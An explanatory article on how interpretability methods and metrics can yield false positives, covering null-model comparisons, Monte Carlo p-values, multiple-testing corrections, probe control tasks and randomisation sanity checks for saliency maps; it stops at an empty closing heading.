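# Testing interpretability metrics for false positives and generalisation

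## What interpretability metrics measure and how they can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training data, but the network learns its rules in training and stores them in millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read directly. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce partial explanations, and metrics that score them. A high score is evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would have scored lower, and in many known cases it would not have.

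### Inside the network

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output, and each position in the list is a neuron. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's starting values and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This lets researchers examine how much a single component added.

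### Five families of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. For an image classifier that has labelled a picture "ship", the scores form a saliency map that highlights the pixels that mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual metric for testing such maps. It overwrites the pixels one after another, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and averages the drop in the classifier's confidence over all steps and images. If the map is right, confidence should fall sharply in the early steps.

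A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations. Its metric is accuracy on held-out examples or, for a numerical property such as a city's latitude, the share of the variation it predicts (R²).

A neuron description is a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as "words for the colour blue". A language model usually writes it from text on which the neuron is strongly active. In simulation scoring, a language model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

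Many neurons defeat a one-line description because they respond to several unrelated concepts, a property with the name polysemanticity, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, count among the major obstacles in the field. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one response. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, its latents, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. One latent might be active on legal prose, another inside quotation marks. A common metric is loss recovered:

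$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here L is the language model's prediction error with its own activations (original), with the SAE's reconstruction of them (reconstructed), or with zeros, averages or noise in their place (ablated). A value of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with its own activations, and 0 means it predicts no better than with the ablation. A more destructive ablation pushes the ratio for an imperfect reconstruction closer to 1. The ratio does not measure whether any single latent means what its label suggests.

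A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern, so after seeing "Anna Berg", the model completes a later "Anna" with "Berg". To test a circuit, researchers intervene on the network, whereas with an ordinary probe they only observe it. They usually measure faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and dividing the remaining performance by that of the whole model.

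In all five families, it helps to distinguish the method, the metric and the finding. For example, training a probe on layer 6 is a method, accuracy is a metric, and 85% is its value. "The network represents sentiment in layer 6" is a finding. It goes well beyond the method and the metric, so it can be false even when the 85% figure is correct.

### The dead salmon and the random network

The standard warning about that gap comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal in each that depends on blood oxygen. Researchers then test each voxel for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person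 must have been feeling. The signal during the photographs differed significantly from the signal during rest in 16 of 8,064 voxels (p < 0.001), including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

Chance accounts for much of this. When there is no effect, a threshold of 0.001 still lets through one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels also carry correlated signals, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. The researchers then applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, one limiting the chance of any false positive across all the tests and the other limiting the expected share of false positives among the reported hits. No active voxels remained under either correction, even with the limit relaxed to 25%. Every major software package for such data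 offered corrections of this kind, but in the journal version of the study Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had used one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, but with random weights, so the model has learned nothing. The model processes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The analysis averages the activations over each sentence, extracts their principal components (the directions along which they vary most) at every layer, and correlates each component with the label. Some of these correlations are significant at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately applies no correction for multiple comparisons, and these weak correlations are not expected to survive one.

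A simple probe on the same random activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, but the analogy with the salmon is weaker here. No information about the photographs reached the salmon's tissue, whereas a random BERT receives the words and turns different words into different activations, so a probe can detect that "awful" was in the sentence. Correcting for multiple comparisons may not remove this result, because the information is in the activations even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons* treats the correlations as the easy case. The hard cases are effects that look large compared with chance but small compared with those in a randomised network. Detecting them requires a Monte Carlo test, which compares the trained network with many randomised copies.

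### False positives and transfer

The salmon and the random BERT are both false positives of a method, because the procedure reported structure in a system that had none. A metric can also produce a false positive, by giving a high score to a wrong explanation. Formal criteria can fail in the same way. Tomsett and colleagues point to a saliency map that assigns equal relevance to every pixel. This map explains nothing, yet it meets three requirements: the scores add up to the output, similar images get similar maps, and two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Running a method on a system without the structure can expose the method's false positives, but testing a metric for them requires an explanation already known to be wrong.

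A finding can also be true but narrow. It may not hold on other inputs. For example, a latent with a clear meaning on web text may not activate on computer code. Methods may also fail to transfer across tasks. Barez and colleagues caution that a method that excels at factual recall may do poorly on reasoning. Transfer across models is the least certain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit analyses study one model, often at one moment in its training. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically does not know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether GPT-2 Small would still have it if trained from a different random start.

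Some researchers hope to study small networks and apply the results to large ones. This relies on the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. But *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when two models share a mechanism. A result can fail to transfer without being a false positive, because a circuit can be real in one model and absent from another. In that case, the mistake is to make a claim about "language models" when the evidence covers only one.

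### Four ways for a result to fail

*The Dead Salmons* sorts the failures of interpretability into four, starting from a general picture of what an explanation is. An explanation, on this view, is a simpler stand-in for the network, and it should give the network's own answers to some set of questions, such as "what is the output on this sentence?" or "what would the output be without this head?" The error of an explanation e is an average over those questions:

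$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher chooses the questions, the class of explanations to consider (linear probes, say, or circuits) and D.

**Estimation error** is the part of a result that comes from the particular sample, random seed or settings. Examples include the salmon's voxels and SAE latents that appear in one training run but not in another with a different seed. More data, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests all help, but these corrections don't fix selection bias. Bennett and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, in which researchers select voxels for their high correlation and then report that same correlation, which comes out too high. Anyone who tries a probe on every layer and reports the best layer's accuracy on the same data used to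 choose it makes the same mistake.

**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation in the chosen class fits badly. For example, a network might output 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. A feature attribution that adds up one score per word cannot describe this network, because each word alone has to score 1, so the two together score 2 when the network outputs 0. Collecting more sentences will not help. The lowest error that any explanation in the class can reach is called the residual risk, and *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting it.

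**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If every positive review in a dataset is long and every negative one is short, a probe that reads sentiment and a probe that reads length get the same accuracy. The data can't distinguish them without a counterexample, such as a short positive review. Methods that intervene on a network can have a related problem when the network contains redundant pathways, since two different circuits may each be enough to produce the same behaviour. Restricting the class of explanations helps with the probes, while further tests, usually more targeted interventions, help with redundant pathways.

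**A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when a number is correct but measures something other than what is claimed. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that learn to solve the differential equations of physics, gives a clear example. A probe with a high R² shows that a physical concept is present in the activations, but not that training put it there, because an untrained network of the same shape also computes many smooth functions of position and time. The random BERT combines this mismatch with estimation error.

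*The Dead Salmons* regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, since ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error and comparison with suitable null models deals with much of the mismatch. A network may well run one particular algorithm, whatever the data reveal, but recovering it requires evidence that singles it out, and whether such evidence exists is in doubt. Preferring simple explanations narrows the candidates, but it can't decide between two that are equally simple and fit equally well.

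### Reliability and validity

Interpretability researchers have borrowed the distinction between reliability and validity from psychologists who design tests. Reliability is the consistency of a test's results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) defines validity as the extent to which a test "measures what it is intended to measure".

Reliability is the easier of the two to check, because it needs no correct answer, only repetition. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for the scores of SAE latent descriptions, using the intraclass correlation coefficient:

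$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance due to stable differences between latents, and the within term is the variance in one latent's score when the procedure changes. Values above 0.75 count as good and values below 0.5 as poor. When the team only reworded the descriptions, simulation scores had an ICC of 0.86 on a small model, Pythia-160M, and 0.93 on the larger Apertus-8B. When they drew a new random set of example texts from the same corpus, the ICC fell to about zero on both models (−0.02 and −0.05). A claim that a metric is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it includes what was varied. Some variation is also not noise. A latent that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may simply be specialised, but a new sample from the same corpus should leave its score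 roughly unchanged.

Tomsett and colleagues note that a valid metric must be reliable, because a number that changes with irrelevant choices cannot be tracking a fixed property of the network. But a reliable metric can still be invalid. *PhysSAE* describes a check that shuffles the values of a physical concept across the points of a grid and tests whether the real arrangement correlates better with the activations than the shuffled ones do. Every concept in the data passed by more than five standard deviations. This result is highly repeatable, but it is useless for deciding what the network learned, because shuffling destroys smoothness and any smooth concept will beat a jagged one. Metrics for saliency maps can fail in the same way. An edge detector returns the same outlines every time, and they resemble the output of several attribution methods, even though it doesn't use the network at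 all. If a metric rewarded maps for tracing the object in the picture, the edge detector would score well on every repetition.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions. One of these, stability, is another name for reliability. The other four are whether attributions match the effects of real interventions; how much of the behaviour the explanation covers; whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to that behaviour; and whether people can use the result. These four come closer to measuring validity, but Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are not the only correct ones and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

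A direct test of validity requires ground truth, an explanation already known to be correct, which nobody has for most networks of interest. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create ground-truth saliency maps by generating images from explicit rules. They could obtain known maps only for very simple models, and results on those models did not predict results on more complex models and datasets.

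## Comparing a result with a null model

Researchers seldom have ground truth for a real network, but they can usually build a null model, a version of the network or the data known to lack the structure they are looking for. If a method scores almost as well on the null model as on the real network, the real score is poor evidence for the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test for any method that yields a numerical score.

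### The procedure

1. State the claim. "Training taught layer 6 to separate positive from negative reviews" is specific enough to test, while "layer 6 understands sentiment" is not.
2. Choose a null model that removes what the claim is about and leaves everything else alone. For a claim about training, this could be the same architecture with random weights, reading the same reviews.
3. Fix the statistic and the threshold before looking at the results. The statistic might be held-out accuracy for a probe, faithfulness for a circuit, or, for a saliency map, the correlation between its scores and the effects of real interventions.
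4. Run the whole method again on every null model, including any step that selects a layer or tunes a setting.
5. Compute a p-value from how often the null models score at least as high as the real one.
6. Correct for the number of tests.
7. Report how far the result exceeds the null, in the metric's own units, alongside the p-value.

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that setting the threshold in advance stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. McCann compared a small transformer's outputs with those of the algorithm it was supposed to have learned, and the mismatch was 1.74 times the preset threshold. Without that threshold, the same result could have passed for a good match.

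*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of a full rerun. Its probe predicts how a language model will respond to a prompt about conflicting values, using the model's activations just before it answers. The probe has 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, so it will fit its training data perfectly even if there is no signal. The researchers therefore score it on held-out examples and choose the penalty on large weights by inner cross-validation. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

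A null model is too easy to beat if it leaves out a selection step used for the real result, such as choosing the best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict correctness in medical question answering, using four models and four styles of wording. The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer was above 0.5 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and reached 0.622 in one. The best layer of a real probe should therefore be compared with the best layer of the null. The probes trained on real labels still beat the null in this comparison, scoring 0.710 to 0.770.

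### What each null model tests

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, tokenizer and inputs | Does training add anything? |
| One block reinitialised | All other trained weights | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Lengths and angles | Does the result depend on particular neurons or directions? |
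| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the fitting procedure reach this score with meaningless labels? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Did later training add the structure? |

The same idea underlies saliency maps from randomised networks, random circuits, and knockoffs, which are decoys that imitate the statistics of real variables.

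**Random weights.** *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded human brain responses to language, describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". If labels carry no information, every ordering of them is equally likely, so shuffling them gives an exact null. Trained and random networks are not interchangeable in this way, so the p-value depends partly on how the researcher draws the random weights. Outperforming a random-weight model is also a very easy test to pass, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges.

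Reinitialising a single block tests a narrower claim. A drop in the score is easiest to interpret when the researcher reads the activations directly after that block, because later blocks receive input unlike anything they saw in training and may fail for that reason alone.

A rotation null multiplies every activation at a layer by the same random orthogonal matrix, which changes all the coordinates but preserves distances. It can't test an ordinary linear probe, which should score the same afterwards because its weights can rotate too. It suits claims about individual neurons or fixed directions. McCann found that the residual streams of independently trained copies of Pythia-70m differ by what looks like a random rotation, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning across copies. For experiments that push activations along one direction, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a related null,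 a random direction drawn to match the spread of the real activations. This tests whether any typical direction would change the output as much.

Shuffling the labels tests the fitting procedure, but it doesn't show which property the probe has learned from the real labels. If positive reviews are also longer, a probe that detects only length will still pass, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and length. The medical study concludes from its shuffled labels that its probes read correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states", but the test can't establish this.

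The shuffle also has to preserve any dependence between labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether a running count is odd or even. Neighbouring labels depend on one another, so the researchers swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real ones scored at least 0.9997.

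A checkpoint from partway through training can help show when a structure formed. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, form abruptly early in training. A checkpoint from before that point would be a suitable null model for them.

The choice of null can reverse a conclusion. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed Pythia models for comparisons between numbers. Probes on the untrained network, at step 0, scored 0.86 to 0.89, while probes with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. A score of 0.86 would look convincing against the shuffled-label null, but not against the untrained network. The training and test pairs shared individual numbers, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token without the network comparing the numbers. The paper therefore does not claim that the models encode the comparison.

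### The p-value

Suppose a researcher runs the method on B null models and obtains B null scores. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores} \geq \text{observed score}\}}{B + 1}$$

With B = 20 null scores, a result that exceeds all of them has p = 1/21, or about 0.048. With B = 100, a result that three null scores match or exceed has p = 4/101, or about 0.040.

The added 1s count the observed result as one more draw from the null. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so the chance of getting p ≤ 0.05 is at most 5% for any B. Without the added 1s, a result that beat all 20 nulls would have p = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

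A small B therefore gives a valid but coarse test, with less power to detect a real effect. More draws need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons* points out that several nulls require no retraining and at most one forward pass. Label shuffling can take even less compute. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. It uses least-squares probes, whose held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher computes the matrix once and each shuffle then takes one multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression.

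### Correcting for many tests

A researcher who probes 12 layers for 50 properties runs 600 tests. If none of the properties is present, a significance threshold of 0.05 will still produce 30 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/600, or about 0.000083. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It suits cases where a single false finding would do serious harm, but it misses many real effects.

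The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{600} \times 0.05$$

All results up to that rank count as findings. For example, the limit at rank 40 is about 0.0033. If the 40th smallest p-value is 0.003 and no larger p-value meets its own limit, the researcher reports 40 findings and should expect at most about two of them to be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive correlation. Researchers need to consider correlation because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

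The number of null models, B, limits what either correction can detect. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a researcher needs at least 11,999 null models to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 600 tests. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and Benjamini-Hochberg gives no significant results unless at least 119 tests are significant together.

One way around this is to record the best score across layers in each null model and compare the best real score with those. This takes one test per property instead of twelve and accounts for the choice of the best layer. Another way is to choose the layer beforehand. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, no main result depends on a layer that the researchers picked after seeing the brain-response scores.

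### Three experiments with probes

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks and tenfold cross-validation.

The sentiment experiment uses 1,000 sentences from IMDb reviews. At each layer of a pretrained BERT, a linear probe predicts positive or negative sentiment from the averaged activations. Every probe beats random guessing by a large margin, but none differs significantly from probes on the same layer of randomly reinitialised BERTs. The pretrained network's advantage grows in the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a significant difference there. In this experiment, beating random guessing is not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment.

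For part-of-speech tags, the researchers took 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a labelled corpus of news text, and trained one logistic regression probe per layer to tag every token. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as earlier studies of BERT had found. Only the probes on these layers are more accurate than those on the randomised networks, and their margin is much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag.

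The third experiment revisits a claim by Gurnee and Tegmark that language models represent geography. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m on their names. This time the null model keeps the trained token embeddings (the starting values for each token) and randomises only the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, about 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Passing them through random blocks lowers this to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks do slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference is about 25 standard deviations.

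That last figure divides the improvement by the spread among the randomised networks, so a modest gain in R² can look very large if those networks have similar scores. The experiment supports the claim that the blocks learned something about geography, but it also shows that much of the apparent map was present before the first block. A comparison with random guessing would not have shown this.

### Control tasks and selectivity

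Comparison with a random network tests what training added to the activations, but a powerful probe may still learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, which trains the same probe to predict arbitrary labels from the same activations.

For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. "Run" might always be an adjective, regardless of the sentence. A probe can predict this tag on new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its label. For predicting which word another word depends on in a sentence's grammar, each distinct word received one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. The selectivity of a probe is

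$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on probes, but describe the control labels only as random. Each word must also keep the same label every time it occurs. If every occurrence got a new random label, even a probe with a huge memory would do no better than chance on the control task in new sentences, so its selectivity would look excellent.

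Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

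A high control score shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it relied on memory for the real task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) went further and rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. In their view, probing estimates how much information the activations hold about a property, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They also questioned why a metric should penalise memorisation, since knowing words is part of knowing a language.

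Pimentel and colleagues use word vectors that ignore context as a baseline, and measure how much more BERT's activations reduce uncertainty about the label. For parts of speech, BERT beat the baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12%. In theory the gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word, yet the estimate was negative in several languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and conclude that researchers need a measure of how easy information is to extract.

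Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered one. Imagine that a sender has to transmit n labels, each with K possible values, to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat with the larger set. The total length in bits is

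$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1 \mid \text{activations})$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the next one. A pattern that a probe can pick up from few examples gives a short code. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on control tags, which are fairly close. The code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Description length therefore separates the two tasks clearly without any need to weaken the probe first.

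Other researchers have found cases where control tasks are poorly suited. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that all success on random labels comes from the probe, when the pretrained model may also help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits control tasks from its study of how language models count characters, on the grounds that its probes have no fixed word labels to memorise.

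Where control tasks fit, they can change a conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover the answers to simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour, from the activations of six models. On the base Llama model, the correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the control probe. The control matched or beat the real probe on all six models, so the paper rejected six results that had looked positive.

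Researchers can also design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Transplants from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore assigns a fixed random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

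### When random layers do as well as trained ones

The main objection to random-weight nulls is that random layers, like those of the random BERT, pass on information that was already in the input. A trained layer that does no better than random ones may therefore still contain plenty of information about parts of speech.

*The Dead Salmons* accepts this point but replies that the test measures something different, namely how much the trained network adds over the random one. Random guessing is a poor baseline because comparing against it credits the network with structure that was already in the input. The paper suggests that a property no linear probe can read from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

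The reply works for claims about what training added, and Pimentel and colleagues give a reason to think these are the claims worth testing. Processing a sentence can lose information but can't add any. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The claim that the information is present is therefore true of nearly any network, including most random ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of claim by calling information "decodable" if a probe can extract it and "emergent" only if the pretrained network also beats a random one of the same architecture.

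A tie with random networks is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples. A failure to beat the null therefore applies only to the chosen statistic and amount of data, and researchers should try a second statistic, such as description length, before concluding that training added nothing.

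A classifier trained only on the text gives another check on how much of a probe's result comes from the input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains one to predict whether a prompt is unsafe from its word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. The classifier is the same kind of model as the probe and uses the same training and test split, so any advantage the probe has must come from the activations.

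*The Dead Salmons* also lists cases that its framework, and therefore these tests, do not cover. One is exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Another is research on whether people find an explanation usable, where the target is human understanding rather than fidelity to the network. The last is any system that researchers can't describe as fixed cause-and-effect rules with a fixed distribution of inputs. An example might be a chatbot whose inputs change with its behaviour because users adapt their questions to its earlier answers.

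## Testing feature attributions by randomising the model

Researchers can also use a random-weight null model to test feature attribution methods. A saliency map has no score comparable to a probe's accuracy, so they compare the maps from the trained and random networks directly. If a method produces nearly the same map for both, the map seems to depend little on what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and reported that some popular methods failed them. Later work found that a reasonable method can fail these tests and that pure noise can pass them.

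### How the methods compute their maps

Let f(x) be a classifier's score for one class on the image x. The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂x, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, often a black image, to the real one:

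$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient as it passes back through the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. At each of these units, Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they no longer show the network's true gradient.

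Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids of activations. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

SHAP starts from a baseline, usually typical training examples, and switches the features one at a time to their values in x. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders, so SHAP does not need gradients. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, but it matters for the theorem discussed below.

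### The two tests of 2018

The first test randomises the weights from the output down.

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Give the output layer new random weights and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At every step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained.

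Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, using both signed and absolute values. For ImageNet they added two measures of visual similarity: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four results were almost exactly zero.

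The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomised. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a fully randomised copy of the network.

Some results depended on the similarity measure. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Grad-CAM passed overall, but its SSIM on ImageNet remained among the highest, close to that of the two methods that failed.

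The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. The network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its attribution maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, many scores changed sign but the digit's outline remained.

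Adebayo and colleagues offer two explanations for why outlines survive randomisation. First, multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its black areas black, so the object remains visible in any method that multiplies by the input. Second, convolution can also preserve outlines. In a network with a single random 3×3 filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges without any training.

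The tests are still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists weight randomisation among its metrics of fidelity, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture. A failure may also have wider consequences than it did in 2018. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that researchers now use attributions to find circuit components and to steer what language models write, so a method that ignores the weights could cause errors in that work too. However, the 2018 verdicts on particular methods are much less secure than they first appeared.

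### When both networks deserve the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task alone can make a method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds to the digit, so a correct map for it may look much the same. The two maps can then agree even if the method depends fully on the weights. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since many of its photographs show one centred object that matches the label.

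Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. Their remedy is to compare the networks on several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big]\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here E is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The 2018 test is the special case with only ordinary tasks.

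They then designed tasks for which they knew roughly what a correct map should highlight. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In others, a shape appeared next to a digit, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third kind, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the tasks with two objects, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant one, and in every task its maps for the trained and random networks clearly differed. The plain gradient did equally well.

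This evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, so it doesn't show how large or how common the differences are. But a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that, once researchers control for the task, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

### Noise, layer order and the choice of similarity measure

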